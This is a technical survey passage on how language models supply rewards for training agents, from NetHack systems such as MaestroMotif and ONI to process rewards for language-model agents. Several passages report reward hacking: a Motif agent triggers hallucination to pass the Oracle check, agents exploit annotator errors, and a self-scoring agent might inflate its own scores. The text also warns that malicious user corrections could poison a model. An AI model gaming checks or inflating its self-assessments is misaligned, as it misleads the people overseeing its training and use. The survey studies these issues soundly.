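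Messages alone gave the annotator too little context to judge these skills. Klissarov and colleagues added the hero's dungeon level and experience level, and showed how the observation had changed over the previous 100 steps. Without the hero's statistics, the system's performance fell to almost 30% of its full level. They also used a stricter threshold than Motif's median, rewarding only the top 15% of scores, or the top 5% for the Discoverer.

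A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote Python functions that determine when each skill can start and when it should stop. It also wrote a function that switches between skills during training. One neural network learned all five skills, with an extra input indicating which was active. The agents received no reward from the game.

The agent needed to practise the skills together in the same episode. It first learned to explore and use stairs, which brought it to shops and altars where it could practise the other skills. When each skill had its own episodes, most of them failed to improve.

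For a new task, the large model writes a new function for choosing skills, checks it with a test it also wrote, and revises the code up to three times. This takes less than a minute and costs a few cents, and the neural network needs no further training. In the comparison below, Motif and the agent trained on the game's rewards each needed several GPU-days of training for every task. In the last column, Llama chooses the game commands directly.

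| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward plus score | Language model acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Reach Delphi, the Oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions (average number) | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Items identified by price (average number) | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
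| Items checked for curses (average number) | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Klissarov and colleagues also tested three multi-step tasks. In one, the agent had to move between the first three levels until it had collected 20 gold pieces and defeated 25 monsters, and then quit the game. MaestroMotif completed this task in 24.8% of attempts. Its success rate was 7.1% on a task that involved gaining experience and then selling an item, and 7.9% on one that involved eating in the Mines before travelling to Delphi. Neither Motif nor the language model acting directly ever completed any of the three.

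The success rates are low, but the gap is large. To test whether the extra knowledge in MaestroMotif's prompts explained some of the gap, Klissarov and colleagues gave the same information to Motif and to the language model acting directly. Neither improved meaningfully, which suggests that splitting the task into skills matters more than the information.

The choice of skills is harder to separate from the results. The same researchers chose the skills and designed the tasks, and the Merchant and Worshipper skills closely match the shop and altar tasks. They acknowledge that the system cannot solve a task if no combination of its skills can. The results for the language model acting directly are also old. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) gives newer models 78 skills written as code, so they no longer have to choose every low-level command in NetHack.

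MaestroMotif combined observations from a Motif agent with observations from a public collection of human NetHack games, without using the actions or rewards from those games. Removing the human games lowered performance, which Klissarov and colleagues attribute to the human games covering a wider range of events. Human recordings can therefore improve a dataset collected by agents, but the experiment did not test whether they could replace one.

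## Labelling the agent's own experience during training: ONI

Motif needs recordings of other players before its agent can start training. ONI, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, starts with an untrained agent and no recordings. While the agent plays, ONI sends some of the messages the agent sees to a language model and updates the reward as the labels come back.

The agent takes about 2,500 steps in the time the annotator needs to produce one label, so most of ONI's engineering is designed to keep the agent from having to wait for labels.

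### The parts of the system

Zheng and colleagues built ONI on Sample Factory, an existing program that trains agents with PPO at high speed on one machine. Sample Factory is asynchronous. It divides the work among separate processes, called workers, which run at the same time without waiting for one another. ONI keeps these workers, extends one of them and adds two new parts:

| Part | Origin | What it does |
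|---|---|---|
| Rollout workers | Sample Factory | Run 480 copies of the game, carry out the agent's actions and save the observations |
| Policy workers | Sample Factory | Run the policy network on observations from many games at once and return actions |
| Learner | Sample Factory, extended | Collects stretches of play, updates the policy, value function and reward model, and keeps the label store |
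| Labelling worker | New | Writes the prompts, sends them out and passes the labels back |
| Language-model server | New | Runs the annotator, Llama 3.1 8B, on a separate machine |

The learner process runs two threads in parallel. The training thread updates the networks and chooses which captions to send for labelling. The feedback thread receives the labels and adds them to the store. Because of this split, incoming labels do not interrupt policy updates.

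On the main machine, the workers keep observations in shared memory and pass each other only their locations, which is much faster than copying them. The annotator runs on another machine because the games and the policy already use most of the main machine's processors. The labelling worker reaches it over HTTP. This adds very little delay because a caption and its label are tiny compared with the games' data. A large enough machine could also run everything.

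### From a message to a reward

Suppose that early in training one of the 480 heroes searches a dead end and the game prints "You find a hidden passage." The rollout worker running that game saves the observation. A policy worker chooses the next action, and the game continues.

A moment later, the learner receives this stretch of play. In the retrieval version of ONI, the training thread looks up the caption in the label store and finds no label. The reward for the step is therefore 0, and the caption joins a last-in, first-out queue for the annotator.

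The labelling worker handles captions in batches of 100. At ONI's average speed of 11.5 labels per second, a batch takes about nine seconds if the server works on one batch at a time. In that time, the 480 games advance by about 250,000 steps in total, or some 500 steps each. The character who found the passage may have died before the annotator's label for that caption, FOO (helpful), is returned.

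The feedback thread then stores the caption with the label 1, which changes the reward in all 480 games from then on. On the tasks with rare rewards, the retrieval version gives the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.5, so the first hidden passage in an episode adds 0.5 to the agent's reward. The second adds about 0.06, because ONI divides the intrinsic reward by the cube of the number of times the caption has appeared in that episode.

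A new message's label arrives too late to reward the play that first produced the message, because ONI uses each batch of play for one round of updates and then moves on to the next. This hardly matters for a common event, which soon happens again. If an event happens only once in a run, its label has no effect on the agent in the retrieval version. With classification, the label can still improve the network's estimates for similar messages, and the network may reward a new message before the annotator has seen it.

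The ranking version uses a growing list instead of this kind of queue. It adds every caption the agent encounters to the list, including repeats, and draws random pairs for the annotator to compare.

### What would stall if training waited

A simpler program would stop and wait for a label whenever it reached a caption without one. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar design. At every step, the program writes a prompt and checks whether it has stored an answer to it. If not, it queries the language model for that step's reward.

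In ONI, the learner updates the policy on batches of 4,096 steps, which the games produce in about 0.15 seconds. If 10% to 20% of the screens have text, a batch contains about 400 to 800 captions. At the start of training, when nearly all of them could be new, labelling them would take 36 to 71 seconds, and the learner would be idle throughout. The rollout workers would soon fill the shared memory and stop, leaving the policy workers with no observations to process.

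These stalls would shorten as the label store filled, but they would not disappear. ONI labels about 810,000 captions in a run, or between one and two per batch. Labelling them takes the annotator the whole 19 to 20 hours of the run, so a program that paused training to wait for the same labels would need about 40 hours. In practice it would need longer, because a language-model server is fastest when it processes many prompts together, and a program that paused after every batch would send it only one or two.

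Zheng and colleagues measured how much speed ONI loses when nothing waits. The games, policy and learner ran on one A100 GPU and 48 processor cores:

| Set-up | Steps per second | Share of full speed | Hours for 2 billion steps at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labelling | 32,000 | 100% | 17.4 |
| Labelling with retrieval | 30,000 | 94% | 18.5 |
| Labelling with a classifier trained alongside | 26,000 | 81% | 21.4 |

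Most of the slowdown comes from training and running the classifier, not from the language model. The drawback is that the reward is always somewhat out of date, and the language model never labels most of the agent's experience.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

Christiano and colleagues had already trained a reward model and a policy at the same time in 2017. They ran three processes asynchronously: one trained the agent, one collected human comparisons of its behaviour, and one fitted the reward model. They found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved the agent and stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. ONI has much the same structure but replaces the people with a language model and runs for far more steps.

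A run starts with very few labels. If the learner updated the classifier once for every policy batch, using 256 labels each time, it would process about 1,750 examples per second while only 11.5 new labels arrived per second. In the first minute, it would process each of the few hundred labelled captions about 150 times. A network can memorise such a small set and then give unreliable answers for anything else, a problem called overfitting.

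Until ONI has 25,000 labels, the feedback thread therefore makes only a few updates to the reward model each time new labels arrive. After that, the training thread updates the model continuously. At the average labelling speed, ONI reaches this threshold after about 36 minutes and 60 million steps, or 3% of the run. Zheng and colleagues do not report what happens with a higher or lower threshold.

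The reward also changes while the agent is learning from it. PPO compares the return from each action with the value function's prediction, which is learned from past rewards. When the label for the hidden passage changes its reward from 0 to 1, the value function still predicts the old return, so PPO strongly reinforces searching. This is useful if the label is right, but if the classifier's estimate for a message falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the reward drops from 1 to 0 and the agent starts to unlearn behaviour it has only just learned.

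How often this happens depends on the type of reward function. With retrieval, a caption's reward before it is divided by the count can change at most once, because each caption gets only one label. With classification, the reward for a caption near the threshold can switch back and forth. With ranking, every update to the network changes the scores a little.

Christiano and colleagues faced the same problem and chose policy gradient methods because these work well with a changing reward. For their robot tasks, they also adjusted the entropy bonus, because the algorithm they used there limits how far the policy can move in one update, and this limit alone might leave the agent exploring too little when the reward changes. ONI also uses a policy gradient method, PPO, with an entropy bonus. Zheng's group did not test how much the changing reward lowers ONI's performance. The closest evidence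 is the comparison with Motif, whose reward stays fixed.

In the ranking version, the reward for an event can also change when the network's score for it does not, because the scores are normalised by a running mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 1.0. If the agent improves and meets good events more often, the mean might rise to 0.6, and the same score would become a reward of only 0.75.

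Blank screens have a large effect on the running mean because they make up most of the agent's experience. This may help explain why the ranking agent failed when Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate captions. An error in the blank caption's score adds little reward directly, because dividing by the count shrinks that reward to almost nothing within a few steps. But the error would also shift the mean, which would change the reward for every other message.

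### Labels that follow the agent

ONI labels the newest captions first, so its labels keep up with the agent's progress. When the agent learns to reach the third level, messages from that level go to the front of the queue.

This arrangement can also correct some of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier wrongly predicts that a new message is helpful, the agent earns a reward for the message and produces it more often. If the message has no label yet, it goes to the front of the queue, and the annotator's label can then correct the classifier. The annotator's own mistakes remain for the rest of the run, however often the agent exploits them.

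The annotator may never reach a caption about a rare event at the bottom of the queue, because newer captions keep going ahead of it. Common captions return to the front when they occur again.

The ranking version adapts more slowly because it draws pairs evenly from all the messages the agent has seen since the run began. After a billion steps, messages from the latest 10 million steps make up only about 1% of the total. If the agent has just discovered a new kind of event, few of the next comparisons will include it.

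ONI also depends on an untrained agent sometimes causing events that the annotator can label as helpful. In NetHack, even an agent that moves at random will sometimes kill a newt or step on gold. In an environment where random actions never produce a helpful event, the agent would get no useful reward.

### Results on NetHack

Zheng and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps on the score task, the Oracle task and the staircase tasks for the third and fourth levels, with five runs per task. They also trained agents without any reward from the game and measured their experience level, depth in the dungeon, gold and number of places visited.

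They compared the three versions of ONI with Motif and with agents trained on the game's reward alone:

| Agent | Score | Staircases on levels 3 and 4 | Oracle | No reward from the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's reward alone | Learns reasonably well | Fails | Fails | Not applicable |
| ONI with retrieval | Slightly below classification | Slightly below classification | Slightly below classification | Progress on all four measures |
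| ONI with classification | Matches Motif | Matches Motif | Does well, but below Motif | Above Motif on three of four measures |
| ONI with ranking | No significant gain over classification | No significant gain over classification | No significant gain over classification | Progress on all four measures |

The results are clearest on the tasks with rare rewards, where all three versions of ONI did significantly better than training on the game's reward alone. Starting from scratch, an agent can therefore learn a useful reward from its own experience and use it to improve in the same run.

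The match with Motif is less certain, because five runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference. It is still notable, because Motif used observations from agents trained on the game score. On the two staircase tasks, ONI's agents did about as well without that score as a reward.

ONI's result on the Oracle task is harder to interpret. The Oracle is somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels, deeper than the other tasks require agents to go. Motif's stored observations came from agents that rushed downwards for points, so they may include more messages from those depths than an ONI agent sees. This could explain why ONI fell short, but nobody has tested it.

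An agent can also succeed at this task without finding the Oracle, because the environment only checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the hero. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how a Motif agent learned to make its hero hallucinate so that this symbol appeared where there was no Oracle, a trick earlier algorithms had never found. Zheng and colleagues mention the loophole but keep the task because its reward is still rare and hard to get. They do not say how many successes came from the loophole, so ONI's lower score may mean that its agents were worse at reaching the Oracle, or only that they used the loophole less often.

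The other tasks test the annotator's judgement only weakly, because a simple reward for word similarity to the goal performed almost as well as ONI on them.

### Why ranking did not help

Zheng's group suggest that ranking's graded rewards, which should be an advantage, didn't matter because the tasks were too early in the game. The agents saw only a small fraction of NetHack's messages, and most of the helpful ones reported simple events such as killing a weak monster or finding a passage. If nearly all helpful events have similar value, a reward of 0 or 1 works almost as well as a graded one. This could also explain why retrieval did well.

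They expect ranking to do better where observations are more varied. That is plausible, but several other differences between the versions could also have held it back:

- Pairs take longer to label, because the annotator has to analyse two messages, so ranking gets fewer labels in the same time.
- The prompt for helpful-or-unhelpful labels includes four worked examples. The ranking prompt, which comes from Motif, has none.
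- The ranking network receives the game's map as well as the message, while the classifier reads only the message. The annotator never sees the map, so this extra input can lead the network to pick up accidental patterns.
- The ranking network learns with steps a tenth as large as the classifier's, and the weight of its reward is also smaller.

The experiment therefore shows that ONI's ranking version, as built, was no better than its classifier on these tasks. It does not settle whether graded rewards are useful in general. A fairer test would give both versions similar prompts and networks and compare them later in the game, where events differ more in value.

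### What "no external data" means

Zheng and colleagues say that ONI learns only from the agent's own experience, without external datasets. This is true of the observations, so the method can be used in an environment that nobody has recorded and that lacks frequent rewards.

But the system still relies on a great deal of outside knowledge. The designer uses the goal sentence in the prompt, and the four examples in the retrieval and classification versions, to tell the annotator what counts as progress. In a new environment, a designer who did not know what progress looks like would struggle to write such a prompt.

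The annotating language model brings far more outside knowledge, because its training text explains what NetHack's monsters, objects and messages mean. It would lack this knowledge for an unfamiliar game, and its labels could be much worse, as they were for the altered version of Wordle.

ONI also needs captions, which NetHack already prints. In environments that don't provide them, a captioning model would have to run fast enough to describe the agent's experience. Zheng and colleagues did not try this.

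People had also adapted the environment and the policy network to NetHack. The network came from an entry-level program for a NetHack competition. In the published experiments, the agent could use ready-made command sequences for eating, drinking potions, improving skills and casting spells. These sequences make the game easier than it would be for an agent that had to learn every command, but they don't make the comparison with Motif unfair, because Motif's agents had similar help.

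All of ONI's experiments took place near the start of one game, NetHack. Without reward from the game, the agents' average depth was no deeper than about the third level, which is near the top of the dungeon. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time, even with outside guides. The agents also played only one of NetHack's 13 characters, the Monk. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found that agents scored much lower with two other characters. They attribute this to the Monk's skill at fighting without weapons, which lets the agent do well early on without learning to use equipment.

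### What ONI saves compared with Motif

ONI takes 19 to 20 hours from start to finish to train a single agent, while Motif's three stages take about three and a half days with the settings described earlier. Part of this gap comes from ONI's different hardware and smaller annotator. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 100,000 pairs, Motif's labelling would take about four hours on eight V100 GPUs, rather than 45 hours, but collecting the dataset would still take about 14 hours.

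The comparison changes when a designer wants to train many agents, because Motif can reuse its labels, while ONI sets up a new annotator for every run and labels the early messages again. Running ONI five times on each of four tasks would occupy the labelling GPU for about 390 hours. Motif's original labels took about 360 GPU hours, with a much larger annotator and older hardware.

A designer could reduce this waste by loading the labels from one run into the next. Messages such as "You find a hidden passage." mean the same thing in every run, so the agent would have a useful reward from its first step. The saved labels would be a stored dataset, but they would come from an ONI agent and could keep growing.

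### Few successors at this scale

No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated ONI's combination of billions of steps and language-model labels collected during training. The closest is Scalable Option Learning (SOL), by Mikael Henaff (also one of ONI's two lead authors) and colleagues. SOL trained NetHack agents for 30 billion steps, 15 times as many as ONI, in about 14 days on one V100.

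SOL's agent learns several skills and a controller that decides which skill to use and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps at a time. On the score task, one skill gets a reward for increasing the score and another for regaining health. In one version, the score skill also receives Motif's intrinsic reward. This agent scored significantly higher than an agent trained with Motif alone, and it was still improving after 30 billion steps.

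These results show that a language-model reward can stay useful over a much longer run. But the reward came from Motif's existing dataset, which was fully labelled before training, so the experiment does not show whether ONI's changing reward would stay useful for as long. At ONI's labelling speed, a 14-day run would produce about 14 million labels, and the agent might reach parts of the game where new labels matter more than they did in ONI's tests.

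In another experiment, Henaff and colleagues learned rewards during training without a language model. They trained a network to recognise which skill was active from the agent's situation, and rewarded each skill more when the network could identify it, which encouraged the skills to behave differently. The network trained on the same GPU as the agent and reduced the speed by only about 7%. On two small tasks based on NetHack, the agents learned more slowly than with hand-chosen rewards but eventually performed about as well. Learning a reward alongside the policy can therefore work well at high speed and add little computation, at least when no slow annotator is involved.

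Other recent work has focused on better labels instead of longer runs. Müller and Kudenko's robot agents learned two of their tasks in one ten-thousandth as many steps as an ONI run, so a slow annotator matters less there. *CoRe* (2026) uses preferences between videos instead of single images, because a video also shows how the scene changes. It leaves a pair of clips out of the reward model's training when the vision-language model judges that they are not comparable.

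*RLAnything* (2026) trains a policy and a reward model together for agents that are language models. Such an agent chooses an action by generating text, which can take as long as judging the result. When it does, the annotator doesn't fall thousands of steps behind the agent.

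## Rewards for agents that are themselves language models

An agent can itself be a language model that browses websites, edits code or clicks through an office program. It reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes text containing a command, which a program carries out. Each action and the observation that follows it make up a turn.

A language-model agent usually takes seconds per turn, while an ONI agent takes about 28,000 steps in one second, so there are far fewer steps to label in a given time. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate desktop software through its graphical user interface (GUI). For each policy update, the agent tried 8 tasks 8 times each, with up to 30 turns per attempt, for a total of at most 1,920 turns.

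The GUI training ran for 120 updates of at most 1,920 turns each, or 230,400 turns in total. An annotator as fast as ONI's could label the turns for one update in under three minutes, and all of them in less than six hours. The GUI judge had more work per turn, because it had to interpret the screen and voted three times, but it could still judge every turn. The system therefore did not need a separate reward model to predict labels for unjudged turns.

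### Rewards for the outcome and for single turns

An outcome reward is one number for a whole attempt. If the task has a definite answer, a program can check it, for instance by running a test on the agent's code. Otherwise a judge can read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. A process reward is a number for a single turn.

Judges that assess whole attempts were used first. In 2024, DigiRL trained agents to control phones and WebRL trained agents to use websites, both with rewards from a model. Wang and colleagues note that each used a training pipeline built for one environment. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges in this early work as generic and not trained on labels for single steps.

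Wan and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first direct comparison between a judge and the checking program it replaces. They trained agents on three groups of desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. On held-out tasks, agents rewarded by the judge succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often than agents rewarded by the program (standard error 1.15 points). The program also measured success in this test, so the choice of measure did not favor the judge.

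An outcome reward gives every turn the same credit. Suppose an agent has to buy a blue shirt in size M. In one attempt, it opens a page for trousers, goes back and then buys the right shirt. The outcome reward makes the detour more likely. In another, it searches well and finds the shirt but orders size L, so the outcome reward makes the good search less likely. These errors partly average out over many attempts, but long tasks have more turns to assign credit to and fewer attempts to average over.

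### Comparing attempts at the same task

PPO needs a value function, which for a language-model agent would usually be a second large network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without it. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares their rewards. For $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

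$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the $G$ rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation. Every token the agent wrote in attempt $i$ gets this advantage, and a clipped update like PPO's then changes the policy.

If two of eight attempts succeed and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage is then 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, so rare rewards are still a problem.

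Many systems respond by discarding groups in which all rewards are equal and generating more. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROSE* that, in some steps of one training run, the agent had to generate up to 5.7 times as many attempts as the batch size required.

A judge can help here because it can rank failures. An attempt that found the right file but broke the code can score higher than one that never found the file. But GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so if a judge gives eight failed attempts scores between 0.10 and 0.12, the resulting advantages are about as large as if some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, even though such small differences may be mostly noise. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes training on agent tasks with a formula that subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread.

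*TRIAGE* (2026) adds process rewards to GRPO. A judge reads each turn with up to five turns before and after it, but does not learn whether the attempt succeeded. It assigns the turn one of four roles, each with a fixed value $c$:

| Role | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | Buying the right item | 1 |
| Useful exploration | Opening a container for the first time | 0.5 |
| No progress, no harm | Clicking a button again after finishing | −0.1 |
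| Regression | Buying the wrong item, repeating a search for known information | −0.5 |

The advantage for turn $k$ is then $A_i + \lambda c_k$, where $\lambda$ is 0.2 or 0.4 depending on the task. The separate value for exploration matters because an agent often has to look around before it can make visible progress. A judge that scored only progress might give opening an empty drawer the same score as a useless click.

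With these settings, the outcome still dominates. In the example with two successes out of eight, when $\lambda$ is 0.2, a harmful turn in a successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 − 0.1 = 1.63, and a decisive turn has 1.93. The algorithm then rescales the advantages across the batch, but the harmful turn still gets far more credit than any turn in a failed attempt.

The correction nevertheless raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent from 79.6% to 87.5% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and from 70.1% to 77.2% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, more than is usual for agents of this kind. When the judge answered without first reasoning, the agents did worse than with plain GRPO on both benchmarks, so the benefit depends on the quality of the labels.

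Wan and colleagues use step scores more cautiously. They add the average score of all steps to the score for the whole attempt, with a weight of 2, and GRPO gives every step in the attempt the same advantage. The reward therefore distinguishes successful attempts with high-scoring steps from those with low-scoring steps, but the agent gets no signal about which steps scored poorly.

### How OpenClaw-RL judges a turn

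OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer. OpenClaw-RL trains the language model behind it while people use it. The system divides the work among four components that run without waiting for one another:

- The user's computer, or a simulated environment in the cloud, carries out the actions.
- A policy server runs the language model and returns its replies.
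- A judge turns the results into training signals.
- A trainer updates the model and sends new weights to the policy server.

ONI also runs its annotator on a separate server. In OpenClaw-RL, the main purpose of this separation is to keep a person from waiting for a reply while the system judges or trains.

Most personal requests have no automatic test, so the judge relies on what happened next. Suppose a teacher asks the assistant to comment on a pupil's homework, and it writes "Correct. Well done!" The teacher replies that the comment should be friendlier and say more about what the pupil did well. This reply reaches the policy server as part of the next request, and the system passes it to the judge along with the assistant's comment.

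The judge votes +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It votes −1 if the user asks for a correction or repeats the request, or if the action caused an error. If the reaction is ambiguous, it votes 0. The judge's prompt explicitly defines a request for changes as negative feedback, so the reply gets a −1 because of the teacher's message.

These rules are easy to apply but can mislead. A command that runs without an error may still be pointless, and a user who moves on may have given up. A user who asks for a change may have changed their mind.

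For tasks with a checkable outcome $o$, Wang and colleagues add the average of the judge's $m$ votes $r_1$ to $r_m$ on the turn:

$$R = o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

They used three votes for GUI tasks and one elsewhere. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the rewards for single turns look like this:

| Attempt | Votes on the turn | Reward for the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | +1, +1, +1 | 2 |
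| Succeeded | +1, −1, −1 | 0.67 |
| Failed | +1, +1, −1 | 0.33 |
| Failed | −1, −1, −1 | −1 |

The votes have much more weight here than the roles do in *TRIAGE*. If all three votes go against a turn in a successful attempt, its reward falls to 0, which is less than a turn in a failed attempt gets with two votes in favour.

GRPO then needs a group of turns to compare. OpenClaw-RL groups turns by their position, so it compares the fifth turn of one attempt with the fifth turns of the others. By then, one agent may be saving a finished document while another is still looking for the menu. Grouping turns from similar situations would be fairer, but Wang and colleagues point out that this is rarely easy in real environments such as a command line.

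### Turning corrections into hints

A vote of −1 marks the model's comment on the homework as bad, but the teacher's message also includes advice on how to improve it. OpenClaw-RL uses this advice in a second training signal.

The judge decides whether the reaction contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Be warmer and mention what the pupil did well." The system adds the hint to the original prompt and runs the model again on the reply it has already written. This measures how the hint changes the probability of each possible next token, without generating a new reply.

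At each position in the reply, the system looks at the four tokens that the model originally found most likely. The advantage of token $v$ is

$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\left(\log \frac{\pi(v \mid \text{with hint})}{\pi(v \mid \text{without hint})},\, -C,\, C\right)$$

Here $w_v$ is the token's share of the four tokens' total probability, and the clip function keeps the logarithm between $-C$ and $C$. For personal agents, $C$ is 1.

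Suppose a student dislikes bold text, and the hint lowers the probability of a bold marker from 0.4 to 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio, 0.25, is about −1.39, and the limit raises it to −1. If the marker had half of the four tokens' combined probability, its advantage is −0.5. Training makes the marker less likely even when the prompt has no hint, so the student should not have to repeat the request in later conversations.

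A poor hint can push the model towards text it would hardly ever write, which makes training unstable. The system therefore generates three hints and keeps the one that changes the model's four most likely tokens least. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, this rule reduced the average number of sessions the simulated users needed to get what they wanted to 12.5, from 15.8 with votes alone. With a randomly chosen hint they needed 16.1, so random hints gave no benefit over votes alone.

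### Results and limits of OpenClaw-RL

The main experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and three simulated users working on school mathematics. A student wanted homework without bold text, numbered lists and other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the model's first reply met the user's preference three times in a row. They compared OpenClaw-RL with Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store notes about the user instead of training the model. Each figure is an average over five runs:

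| Method | Three users sharing one model | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone is slow, partly because many reactions contain no correction. Votes are available more often, and combining them with hints worked best in both settings. When each user had a separate model, however, the combination only tied with the memory systems. Those systems lengthen every prompt with their notes, while training adds no computation to later replies. But training needs its own hardware, and a user can read or delete a note far more easily than a change to a model's weights.

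In this experiment, a user asks each question once and gets one reply. There is no group of replies to compare, so the vote itself serves as the advantage. A training update follows every 16 samples.

The users were the weakest part of the test. Another language model played all three, and simple rules defined their preferences: no AI-style formatting, at least 100 tokens of grading, and phrases such as "well done!" Real people change their minds, sometimes give bad advice, and have preferences that are harder to check. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading or malicious corrections could poison the model, and that its weights could end up containing private information.

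Experiments on agents with checkable tasks compared outcome rewards alone with outcome and process rewards together. After 250 updates, a mathematics agent that could call tools scored 0.25 on the AIME 2024 competition with both kinds of reward and 0.19 with outcome rewards alone. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems.

The GUI agent scored 0.33 with both process and outcome rewards and 0.31 with outcome rewards alone. Wang and colleagues measured this on the tasks they used for training, so the result doesn't show that the agent could handle new ones. The gap is also small enough that it could be due to variation between runs. When Wan and colleagues repeated training runs on the same benchmark, success on the training tasks had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The ten-run results in *TRIAGE* are stronger evidence that process rewards help.

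The judge also used two of the eight GPUs in the personal-agent experiment, one to produce votes and hints and one to compute the token probabilities. A fair comparison would give those two GPUs to the agent without process rewards as well, so that it could make more attempts in the same time.

### An agent that scores its own attempts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, let the agent be its own judge. After each attempt, the agent reviews what it did and estimates how much of the task it completed, as a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. The intrinsic reward depends on whether this beats the agent's record on the task:

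$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(\phi - \Phi,\, 0)$$

The baseline $\Phi$ starts at 0. After each group of attempts at the task, it rises to the group's success rate if that rate exceeds $\Phi$, and otherwise stays the same.

Suppose a shopping agent finds the right shirt but doesn't pay for it, and scores its own attempt 0.6. If 25% of attempts succeeded in its best group so far, that rate is the baseline, and the intrinsic reward is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. Once a group has reached a 75% success rate, the same attempt gets no intrinsic reward. The agent therefore has less reason to keep seeking credit for partial work as it masters the task. On a task it never solves, however, the baseline stays at 0, and the agent keeps receiving the full score for partial work.

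An agent that scores itself could learn to inflate its scores. Zhang and colleagues try two ways of keeping the scores accurate. In the first, before the agent scores an attempt, it is told whether the attempt succeeded and shown an earlier attempt at the same task that had the opposite result. In the second, the agent also predicts whether it succeeded and gets an extra reward if the prediction is right.

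This extra reward covers only the prediction of success or failure, not $\phi$, the number that sets the intrinsic reward. The formula multiplies the extra reward by the task reward, so if a failed attempt has a task reward of zero, the agent gets no extra reward for correctly predicting failure.

RetroAgent improved success over GRPO by 18.3% on ALFWorld, 15.4% on WebShop, 27.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 8.9% on MineSweeper. The agent also records lessons from past attempts and retrieves them for similar tasks, so these gains come from both the intrinsic reward and the memory.

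### Distilling a slow judge into a fast reward model

Some judges are too slow to use at every update, even when the number of outputs is manageable. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such a judge at the shopping platform Taobao, where language models predict which kinds of products a customer may want and write short explanations for the recommendations.

The judge for explanations has seven evaluators, each checking one quality, such as relevance, factual accuracy or timeliness. Another model, the senior reviewer, combines their findings into a grade of superior, average or bad. One serious defect is enough for a bad grade. Grading each output takes several model calls, and three grades are too coarse to separate outputs of similar quality.

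The RecGPT team therefore trained a reward model on the judge's grades. It starts as a copy of the judge's network, but a new final layer produces a single number between 0 and 1 in place of text. For each superior output $y$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)} + \sum_{y'} e^{f(y')}}$$

where $f$ is the reward model's score and the sum covers all average and bad outputs in the group. Average outputs have the same loss against the bad ones. With only one lower-graded output, this is the Bradley-Terry loss that Motif uses for pairs.

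The reward model may be as large as the judge, but it is faster because it doesn't have to write out an analysis. In product prediction, the trained system put the right item among its 30 suggestions 32.6% of the time, compared with 31.2% when the reward model learned each grade separately. Human raters gave the top grade to 40.7% and 37.6% of the two versions' explanations, respectively. The report doesn't compare either version with a system trained directly on the judge's grades, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by replacing the judge with a reward model. Each output is also a single piece of text, which is easier to score than one turn in a long task.

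*PAIR* (2026) applies a similar idea to single turns. Its reward model consists of two small linear functions that take as input values the agent's own network has already computed. Scoring a turn takes about 0.2 milliseconds. In a small experiment with 500 updates and up to 20,000 turns, scoring takes a few seconds in total, while a language-model judge would need about 2.8 GPU-hours.

At the larger scale that *PAIR* describes as typical for production, a run has about 770,000 turns, and the same judge would need roughly 108 GPU-hours. A company can afford that, but it would be a burden for a small laboratory. A fast reward model becomes useful again at this scale, for the same reason as in NetHack.

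### Training while some attempts are unfinished

Attempts at the same kind of task can differ greatly in length. In ROSE, Gao and colleagues found that three quarters of the attempts in a batch finished within the first 30% of the batch's running time. If training waits for the last attempt, many GPUs sit idle for most of that time.

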